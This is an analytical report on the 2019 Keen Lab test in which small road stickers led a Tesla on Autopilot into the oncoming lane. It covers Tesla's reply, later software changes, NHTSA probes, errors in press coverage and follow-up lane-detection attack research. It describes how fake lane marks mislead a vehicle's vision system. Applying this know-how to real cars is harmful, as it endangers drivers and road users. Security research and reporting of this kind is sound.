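To cause a collision, the saboteur would also need a suitable intersection, a Tesla with the right software, a driver using Autosteer there, and an oncoming car close enough to hit. Finding a sticker layout that works could take many attempts. Someone who just wanted to cause a crash would have easier and more reliable methods.

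Tesla's statement that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research fits with this. It is reasonable evidence that attacks were at least rare, because Tesla had millions of chances to hear about one from customers' daily driving. It is weaker evidence that small marks never misled a car, because a driver who felt the car pull to one side and corrected it might not report it, and would be unlikely to go back and look for a strip of tape on the road.

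Outsiders have little chance to check such a claim, even after a serious crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the company's account of the crash was redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with redacted federal records. Neither article suggests that road markings were involved, but the redactions mean that the public must largely rely on Tesla's word for what its cars were responding to.

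### What has Tesla changed since 2019?

Tesla has changed its cars a great deal since the test, but there is no public evidence that any of the changes was meant to stop them from following false lane lines or had that effect.

In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autopilot with new Model 3 and Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, Jacobs explains in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*. These cars now come with cruise control that adjusts to traffic but does not steer. *What Autonomy Features Come Standard On New Tesla Vehicle Purchases*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that the base Cybertruck also lost Autopilot, while the Model S, the Model X and the most expensive Cybertruck come with FSD.

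Buyers of the affected models who want Autosteer must now get it through FSD. Tesla sold FSD outright for $8,000 until 14 February 2026 and has since offered it only by subscription, initially at $99 a month.

Asianet Newsable links the decision to pressure from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which ruled in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The department gave Tesla 60 days to fix its marketing or face a suspension of its dealer licence. The dispute was about what customers thought they were buying and was unrelated to the stickers.

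The switch to FSD matters more for the sticker question than the change of name, because FSD is meant to drive on ordinary streets as well as highways and to handle traffic lights and stop signs. The lab's result came from an intersection, and driving through intersections is now normal use, so Tesla would find it harder to dismiss a failure there as misuse.

The software also makes decisions differently now. Tesla describes FSD version 15 as an "end-to-end driving network". In an end-to-end system, training shapes every step from camera image to driving decision, so engineers don't have to write separate rules for steps such as filtering lane lines, which they did in 2018.

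Small stickers could be less effective against an end-to-end network. The old software apparently mistook the far-side centre line for the right-hand line partway through the turn, and an end-to-end network might not have a step where that mistake could occur. It could also learn to use the rest of the scene, including parked cars, signs and the shape of the road, to recognise that a line leads the wrong way.

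A network trained on human driving could also learn to follow misleading marks, because people usually keep to painted lines and it will learn to do the same. How small or faint a mark it would follow is an open question. In its announcement of version 15, Tesla promises "25x better handling of safety critical cases" but does not define those cases or mention misleading markings. The figure is Tesla's own, and the first version 15 builds went only to members of its early access program.

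Newer Teslas have no radar to help catch a camera error. The 2018 car had radar, which Jing and colleagues suggested using to detect the oncoming lane. Tesla's cars now rely solely on cameras to detect problems on the road, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

Lane-departure functions could possibly catch this kind of error, but the warning in the 2018 software used the same detected lines as the steering. If the software mistook a false line for the edge of the lane, the car could follow it without triggering the warning. A newer function would help only if it detected something else, such as the edge of the road or an approaching car.

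### Teslas in opposing lanes without stickers

US regulators have since received reports of Teslas entering opposing lanes, with no suggestion of tampering. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths.

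One group of reports is close to what the lab described. NHTSA had identified 18 complaints, two crash reports from its mandatory reporting scheme and two media reports alleging that a Tesla did one of the following:

- entered an opposing lane during or after a turn
- crossed a double yellow line while going straight
- tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction despite the signs

Other reports involved cars that ran red lights or ignored turn-only lanes. Several red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action there. These incidents involved traffic signals, but they show that one location can cause errors in several cars that run similar software.

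These are allegations, and NHTSA had not concluded that FSD was defective. They also involve different software from the version the lab tested. They are not evidence that stickers would fool a current Tesla, and nobody has claimed that stickers caused any of the alleged incidents.

These incidents do bear on Tesla's argument that the driver can override Autopilot. Some of the cars appeared to enter an opposing lane, giving the driver little warning or chance to intervene. NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible, but it is still asking whether some manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". Tesla's 2019 reply did not allow for that possibility.

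The number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for data. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to assess each crash, including whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and records any alerts and the driver's steering and braking.

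Data like these would show when each car began to leave its lane, when the driver responded, and how far the car had moved by then. They would test the override argument far better than an assumed acceleration and a reaction time from a study of braking. Digital Trends' timeline of events up to October 2026 lists the opening of the investigation but no outcome.

A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024 to assess how FSD detects and responds to poor visibility, has gone further. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that could lead to a recall of about 3.2 million vehicles. The Associated Press reported that the agency was examining nine crashes in which FSD failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of them.

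The visibility investigation also concerns how much warning a driver gets when the cameras fail, although it is not about lane markings. In the sticker test, the software confidently detected a line that wasn't there, so a system that warns drivers only when camera visibility is poor might not have warned them.

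## How did journalists and researchers judge the result?

Journalists correctly reported that stickers on the road had led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. Many added details the lab had not reported, such as the number or colour of the stickers, and few mentioned that the lab had failed to hide a real lane line discreetly. Outside commentators accepted the result but disagreed about whether it showed a fault in the car. Researchers who later studied lane detection treated the test as a useful example, but it gave them no success rate to cite.

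### How the story spread

The lab announced its findings on Friday, 29 March 2019. Forbes' *Hackers Use Little Stickers To Trick Tesla Autopilot Into The Wrong Lane* (2019), published the following Monday, was one of the more careful accounts. It described both lane tests in the correct order and explained that the lab expected the car to mistake the stickers for a continuation of the right lane. But it wrongly described the three tiny squares from the image test as being on the road, when the researchers had painted them into a picture.

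Forbes added that the drive took place on a test track. GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* described a closed road. The lab's white paper mentions only an intersection, and neither outlet gave a source for its description. Their descriptions are plausible because the lab did not report any other cars at the scene.

Ars Technica's account had more influence on other outlets. Slashdot's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic* quoted a long passage from it, including the claim that the lab had put three stickers "nearly invisible to drivers" on the road. Techzine's *Researchers mislead Tesla Autopilot to drive against traffic* and The Daily Beast's *Researchers Trick Tesla’s Autopilot to Steer Into Oncoming Traffic* both credited Ars Technica for the three stickers. Sophos News' *Researchers trick Tesla’s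 Autopilot into driving into oncoming traffic* (2019) described them in almost the same words. These outlets probably all relied on one article, so their agreement is weak evidence that there were three stickers.

Other mistakes had other sources. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* blamed a flaw in the car's firmware, its built-in software. Dellinger wrote in Digital Trends' *Tiny red stickers managed to trick Tesla’s Autopilot software* that the stickers were red. Felton (2019) wrote in *Hackers Make Tesla Autopilot Swerve Into Oncoming Traffic Using Just Stickers* that there were three stickers, as Ars Technica had.

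| Claim | Who reported it | What the lab reported |
|---|---|---|
| There were three stickers on the road | Ars Technica (quoted by Slashdot), Sophos News, Felton, Futurism, CyberScoop | Three squares in the image test, but only "some small stickers" on the road |
| The stickers lay over existing markings or changed their shape | CyberScoop, GearBrain | The stickers lay in an intersection |
| The stickers were red | Dellinger | Red marks in the figures show where the stickers were |
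| Drivers could hardly see the stickers | Ars Technica (quoted by Slashdot), Sophos News, Futurism, Techzine | The materials were "unobtrusive"; no test with drivers |
| A firmware flaw let outsiders push the car into the opposite lane | CyberScoop | The lane tests did not require hacking the car |
| The car believed it should change lanes | Dellinger, GearBrain | The car took the stickers for its own right-hand line |
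| The wipers reacted only to images fed into the system | Ars Technica (quoted by Slashdot), Sophos News | They also reacted to a television in front of the car |

### Mistakes that changed the story

Dellinger probably took the colour red from the white paper's figures, which mark the stickers with red dashes in a diagram and red circles in a photograph. Schrader wrote that the stickers in the lab's video were white but, rather than treating the red ones as a mistake, presented them as a second successful test with stickers that people would notice less. The white paper describes only one road test with a fake lane.

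The colour of the marks matters because lane paint is often white, so a row of white marks crudely resembles a lane line. If the car had followed small red marks instead, the difference between what the software detects as a line and what a person sees as one would have been much greater.

The claim that the stickers lay over existing markings also makes the attack sound more powerful than it was. On a marked road, the software would have had real lines to compare with the false one. In the lab's test, it had none until the lines on the far side came into view. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* made a similar mistake by saying that three stickers were in the middle of a lane.

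CyberScoop and GearBrain may have confused the two lane tests, since the lab placed patches around a real line when it tried to hide the line. Tesla may have added to the confusion by giving "placing tape on the road or altering lane lines" as examples of what the researchers had done. GearBrain quoted this with "and" instead of "or".

According to the lab, the car was steering to stay in its lane but had misidentified where the lane went. Several outlets misunderstood this. Dellinger and GearBrain wrote that the system had determined that it should change lanes, and TechSpot suggested that it had mistaken the stickers for a merge or turn marking. The Register wrote that the network had wrongly detected that the car was in the wrong lane or drifting, and swerved to correct this.

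This difference affects which safeguards could have helped. Autopilot at that time prompted the driver to confirm a lane change, and Sophos News pointed out that the car had followed the fake path without such a prompt. If the lab's explanation is right, the software gave no prompt because it had not registered a lane change, so a stricter confirmation rule would not have stopped the car.

CyberScoop's opening sentence combined two separate findings by saying that a firmware vulnerability let outsiders take over the steering and push the car into an opposite lane, although the next sentence correctly described the stickers. The vulnerability mattered for the gamepad steering hack, but a reader could easily conclude that a software patch had also fixed the sticker problem. Dellinger left a similar impression by writing that Tesla had reported the problems fixed, when Tesla had claimed this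 only for the main vulnerability. MIT Technology Review distinguished the two findings, reporting a fix for the steering hack and Tesla's objection to the stickers.

In covering the wiper test, Ars Technica mentioned an altered panda picture from earlier research as a comparison, to show how small changes can mislead image recognition. Sophos News then mistakenly credited the Tencent researchers with altering the picture.

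The two most repeated claims, that there were three stickers and that they were "nearly invisible", are harder to call wrong. There may well have been three on the road, and reporters could have counted them in the video, but the lab never put a number in writing. The lab called the stickers "inconspicuous" and "unobtrusive", words for something a person can see but may not notice. Schneier, who linked to a photograph of the stickers, agreed that they were unobtrusive.

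The description "nearly invisible" also matters to Tesla's defence, because a driver who could see the stickers would have at least some chance to take over before the car turned. If they were practically invisible, the driver's first warning would be the swerve. The lab never tested what drivers noticed, so its evidence doesn't support calling the stickers "nearly invisible".

### What the coverage got right

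Most accounts made clear that the stickers worked without anyone hacking the car. Electrek stayed close to the lab's own wording and did not say how many stickers the lab used. FreightWaves correctly said the stickers were in an intersection and reported that the car treated them as an extension of a lane.

Some outlets also explained that Autopilot was a driver-assistance system. The Register compared it to a superior kind of cruise control, and Sophos News objected that it was "not really an autopilot". Felton instead introduced the test with polls on self-driving cars, including a Reuters poll in which half of US adults considered them more dangerous than conventional vehicles. That comparison doesn't fit very well, because a Level 2 car relies on its driver to catch mistakes that a self-driving car would have to catch itself.

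The failed attempt to hide a real lane line discreetly received much less attention. Forbes accurately reported that the patches had worked but were too conspicuous. Schrader, relying on an article in IEEE Spectrum, credited Tesla for how much blurring it took before Autopilot ignored a line. Felton quoted the lab's conclusion that it would be difficult for an attacker to hide a line discreetly, but also wrote that the system had easily recognised the altered markings. In fact, the patches had hidden the line on the road.

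Leftlane News reported the lab's verdict of "good robustness", and Sophos News quoted the phrase without describing the test behind it. The Register presented the lane-hiding test as a success, reporting that the stickers made the car miss some lane markings and then fail to steer correctly, but the white paper shows only a line missing from the car's display. Electrek, MIT Technology Review, Futurism, FreightWaves, GearBrain and Dellinger didn't mention that the lab had failed to hide a line discreetly.

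Leaving out this failure made Tesla's lane detection look worse than the lab had found it. It also left out the reason for the sticker test, which the lab ran because real lines were so hard to hide. Futurism explained that a system trained to accept broken or faded lines might accept stickers too, but it stated as fact that Tesla had trained its system this way. The lab only suspected this, and Leftlane News kept that uncertainty with the word "presumably".

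### A general problem of machine learning?

Within a week of the lab's announcement, Bruce Schneier described the test as an example of "machine learning's big problem". He thought the problem would be much harder to solve than many people believed.

His post was mostly the lab's abstract and gave no argument for this view, but the poor record of defences against adversarial examples supports it. If that record continues, carmakers can't expect to find a training method that makes a camera system immune to misleading marks.

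Tesla might still have been able to prevent this particular drive without solving the general problem, because the lab's proposed check for oncoming lanes could work even if the network mistook stickers for paint.

Stephen Smoogen commented on Schneier's post that similar things routinely fool people on the road. He said this is why there are so many rules about the colour of road paint and the placement of signs.

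Slashdot readers argued about whether a person would have followed the stickers. One wrote that a human who saw lane markings lead into oncoming traffic would suspect a trick and ignore them. Others replied that old and new markings often overlap at roadworks and confuse drivers, who may then follow the vehicles around them. These public comments carry little weight as evidence, but they describe a cue that the car lacked in the lab's test, because the intersection had no other traffic to follow.

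In another exchange, one reader wrote that if one Tesla has a problem, all Teslas have it, and another answered that a single software update can fix them all. Both points are reasonable for cars with the same hardware and software. A second Tesla might well misread the same stickers, whereas one human driver's mistake at an intersection doesn't mean the next driver will repeat it. But the lab tested only one car and didn't report how consistently it reacted.

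### A bug, a design weakness or a booby trap?

Enrique Dans, the business school professor who compared the stickers to a booby trap, also told FreightWaves that the findings were interesting and "might merit some actions from Tesla" to improve how the car behaved in certain circumstances. He and the lab were fairly close on what should be done, because the lab also wanted carmakers to improve their products.

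Dans and Tencent Keen Security Lab disagreed about what to call the problem. Dans denied that it was a bug or a problem with the software. The lab called it a "potential high-risk design weakness" in its white paper and listed it among "potential product defects" in the conclusion. If a bug is code that doesn't do what its programmers intended, Dans may be right, because Autosteer was supposed to follow the lane lines that the camera detected. But Tesla presumably didn't intend the camera to detect lane lines in a few stickers. "Design weakness" is a better term than "bug" for a design that works as specified but is still unsafe.

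FreightWaves reported in its opening paragraph that, according to experts, the test fell outside "the accepted scope of attacks against autonomous vehicles". In his quoted remarks, Dans, the only outside expert it named, discussed the difficulty of setting a limit for this kind of interference but didn't mention an accepted scope. FreightWaves did not explain who had agreed on the scope or what it included.

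Researchers had already established tampering with a car's surroundings as a subject of study. Sophos News noted that researchers had shown in 2017 that stickers on road signs could confuse autonomous cars, and MIT Technology Review mentioned Dawn Song's work on altered stop signs in its report on the Tesla test. A security researcher in 2019 would therefore have had little reason to consider road stickers an illegitimate method.

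According to Sophos News, companies' efforts to secure self-driving systems did not then address changes to the physical environment, and the Keen researchers thought such attacks should influence how companies design their cars. Sophos News doubted that attackers would paint lines or place stickers on a highway. Doubt about the likelihood of an attack doesn't settle whether a carmaker should guard against one.

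Schrader, again relying on IEEE Spectrum, also questioned the lab's motives. Tencent wanted to develop its own autonomous driving systems, which gave the lab an extra incentive to find flaws in a competitor's. Tencent's investment in Tesla gave it the opposite incentive. The rivalry is a poor reason to doubt that the stickers worked, because Tesla could have disputed the result and did not. It might have encouraged the lab to call the attack "simple to deploy" without reporting how many attempts it took, although researchers with no product to sell make such claims too.

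The AI Incident Database recorded the test as *Incident 159*, which describes Autopilot's lane recognition as "allegedly vulnerable" and notes that Tesla questioned whether the attacks were practical. The database later downgraded the entry from an incident to an issue because it did not meet the current criteria. The change fits a demonstration with no reported victim, but it does not mean the vulnerability was imaginary.

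### The test in later research

Accounts of the test kept changing after the first news reports. In a 2020 article about altered speed limit signs, MIT Technology Review listed the stickers among a growing "mountain of research" on attacks against machine learning. It wrote that hackers had tricked a Tesla into veering into the wrong lane "in traffic". The lab had not reported any traffic, and traffic would have made the demonstration much more dangerous.

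Some researchers were more sceptical than the press, which took the test as proof of a danger on ordinary roads. The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* treated the fake lane as something nobody had yet demonstrated in real driving conditions. Keen Lab's white paper described the test so briefly that both interpretations were possible.

Sato and colleagues used the test mainly as a comparison for their own work. In the abstract of their 2021 conference paper, they claim to be the first to "systematically study" the security of modern lane-centering systems against physical attacks in the conditions those systems are designed for. That wording excludes the lab's test, which they had criticised for its unsystematic stickers and unmarked stretch of road.

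In their abstract, Sato and colleagues reported evaluating their attack in 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real drives, with a success rate above 97.5% and an average time to success below 0.903 seconds. They also found that the attack could still cause a crash every time in the scenarios they tested, despite common safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The lab reported no comparable figures for its stickers.

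However, the lab put marks on a real road and let a carmaker's own software steer in response. Sato and colleagues did not test this; in their real-car experiment, they fed a false lane result directly into OpenPilot. Their success rate can't fill the gap in the lab's account because it comes from a different attack on different software.

Jing and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference and made a different claim, to be the first to investigate lane detection in a real vehicle. Although five of its eight authors were affiliated with the lab, the paper does not cite the 2019 white paper, so a reader who comes across both could mistake them for independent discoveries.

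In a separate 2021 paper, Sato and Chen classified the test as a "drawing-lane-line attack". Under that classification, the stickers are one example of a method that other researchers can vary and measure without copying the lab's exact layout.
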